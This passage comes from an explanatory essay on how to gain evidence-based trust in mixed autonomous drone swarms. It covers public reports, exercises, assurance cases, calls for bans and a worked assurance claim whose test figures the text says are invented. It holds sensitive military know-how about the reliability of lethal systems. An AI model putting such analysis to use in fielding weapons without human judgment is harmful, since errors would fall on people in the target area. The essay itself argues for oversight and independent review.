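| AUKUS | Joint work that fed into the British project | None | None reported |
| Swarm Forge and Auterion | Coordinated attacks on a real tank and three inflatable ones | Targets hit | Press coverage of the tank demonstration |
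| Ukraine | Drones attacking targets autonomously | About 6,000 strikes, by the maker's count | None reported |

None of these accounts gives a failure rate, a count of operators' errors or a measurement of trust. The OFFSET researchers published more, including the commanders' workload and the loss of the older quadcopters. A government may have good reasons to keep failure rates from an enemy, but officials can give those rates to an independent reviewer with the right clearance.

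Contests don't supply the missing evidence either. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one competition. A ranking identifies the best entries, but even those may fail too often to field.

### Exercises, assurance cases and bans

Many people in the armed forces hold that trust comes from flying together. The drone operators Parnell and colleagues interviewed put experience first, and Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters says the British trials have left the Army "more informed and empowered". The best argument for this view is that exercises include things designers forget, such as the traffic jams at OFFSET's launches. Operators also learn when to step in, which they can't learn from any proof about the drones.

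Exercises can raise trust without providing much evidence. Suppose a swarm makes a dangerous recommendation in one of every 50 missions on average. An operator who flies 20 missions has a 67% chance of never seeing one, and will probably finish the exercise trusting the swarm more than they should. Instructors can reduce this problem by planting faults and scoring the response, although this turns the exercise into a test.

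Many safety engineers would ask for an assurance case, a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim about safety. The claim states the conditions under which it holds, and the engineer divides it into parts and gives the evidence for each. For a mixed swarm, an assurance case lets a reader see which parts depend on which composition, and so what to recheck after a drone is lost or updated, which a collection of test reports doesn't.

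An assurance case can also become mere paperwork, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod, which killed 14 people in Afghanistan in 2006, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for thirty years. The usual remedy is to have outsiders look for flaws in the argument. The Nimrod's loss is also a reason not to rely on flying experience alone.

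Some critics would bar certain weapons whatever the tests show. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a ban on systems that can decide by themselves to take human life. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates others. Until then, it wants transparent reviews and few waivers under Directive 3000.09.

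Opponents' strongest argument is that it is wrong for a machine to choose which person to kill, however accurately it chooses. Their argument about prediction applies particularly to mixed swarms, because a commander who can't foresee what the group will do after losing a relay can't properly judge whether an attack would be lawful.

Defenders of these weapons reply that people also kill the wrong targets, and that a system protecting a ship from dozens of missiles can't wait for a person to approve each shot. They can also point out that governments have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, and Just Security attributes the lack of progress partly to disputes over definitions. But the ship's system shoots at missiles, and many proposed bans are aimed at weapons that select people as targets. Better test results can at least partly address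 the worry that a swarm is hard to predict, but not the objection to letting a machine choose whom to attack. A government has to settle that objection before it asks whether a swarm is reliable enough.

A person approves every target for the eleven drones, so a ban on machines that choose whom to kill would probably not cover them. The critics could still question whether that approval is meaningful. The question is practical because revised American targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

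### An assurance claim for the eleven drones

Suppose the engineers preparing the swarm for fielding claim that the swarm and a trained operator will attack the wrong thing or the wrong place in fewer than 3 missions out of 100. The claim covers daytime searches of the valley in clear weather, with at least three scouts, two strike drones and one relay working. The test results below are invented.

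| Part of the claim | Evidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts rarely recommend a wrong target | One wrong recommendation in each of 8 missions out of 300 | 5.5% of missions |
| Operators reject most wrong recommendations | Operators accepted 6 of 60 that researchers planted in a simulator | 21.5% accepted |
| A target's position is right to within 30 metres | No larger error in 300 missions, measured against surveyed points on the ground | 1.4% of missions |
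| No strike drone attacks without approval | A proof of the arming rule, and a separate gate that enforces it | Treated as zero |

The three percentages are upper limits, set high enough that all three hold at once with 95% confidence. The swarm attacks a wrong target only if it recommends one and the operator accepts it, so the upper limit for such attacks is 5.5% × 21.5%, or about 1.2% of missions. Adding 1.4% for wrong positions gives 2.6%, so the claim holds, but narrowly.

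The zero in the last row comes from the proof. If the engineers relied instead on 300 missions without an unapproved attack, they would have to add roughly another 1.4%, bringing the total to about 4%. The claim therefore depends on the proof matching the real aircraft, including the gate's wiring and any message that could unlock it by mistake.

The operators are the most likely reason the total would exceed 3%. It does so if they accept more than about 29% of wrong recommendations in combat, and it reaches 6.9% if they accept all of them. They will probably do worse in combat than in the simulator, because they may be tired or have several reports waiting, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones.

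Multiplying the two percentages also assumes that operators would catch the scouts' real mistakes as often as the planted ones. A good decoy could fool both the scout's software and the person looking at its picture. Showing the eight wrong recommendations from the trials to 30 operators would produce 240 decisions, but about only eight mistakes. The engineers would learn more by also building convincing decoys and testing the operators on those.

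The flight evidence for each composition is also weaker than it looks. With the original eleven drones, 18 compositions meet the minimum of three scouts, two strike drones and one relay. If 300 missions were spread evenly, each composition would get about 17. Seventeen missions without a position error would, by themselves, only support an error rate below about 16%. The claim therefore applies to the average over the compositions flown, and an operator whose swarm is down to the minimum has much weaker evidence. The engineers could fly more missions with the minimum composition or raise the minimum.

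The claim doesn't cover missiles the scouts overlook or missions the swarm fails to finish, which need separate claims. It also doesn't establish whether 3 wrong attacks in 100 missions is acceptable. More testing can't settle that, because it depends on who is in the valley and what the commander would otherwise use.

Finally, before the swarm is fielded, the engineers should list the events that would void the claim. Most of these events affect only part of the claim, so some of the drones can often keep working.

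| Event | What it undermines | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| New recognition software on the scouts | The record of wrong recommendations | Searching, with the strike drones held back |
| Fewer than three scouts left | The range of compositions tested | Searching, with the strike drones held back |
| Last relay lost | The operator's approval and the position signal | Nothing that needs a target; strike drones break off |
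| Reports start passing through both relays | The 30-metre limit, because the error can reach 49 metres | Searching, and strikes after a fresh report through one relay |
| An ally's scout joins | The tests of software and composition | Missions in which the other drones ignore its reports |
| Fog, nightfall or a different valley | All the evidence from flights | Searching, with people checking every report |
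| A new display or an untrained operator | The rate at which operators accept wrong recommendations | Searching |
| A convincing decoy, a wrong attack or a near miss | The figures for both scouts and operators | Searching, until someone has found the cause |

Software can detect some of these events, such as a lost relay or an unfamiliar version number, and lock the strike drones automatically. It is much less likely to detect a new decoy or an exhausted operator, so the unit also needs someone with authority to suspend strikes and a rule for what evidence is needed before strikes resume.
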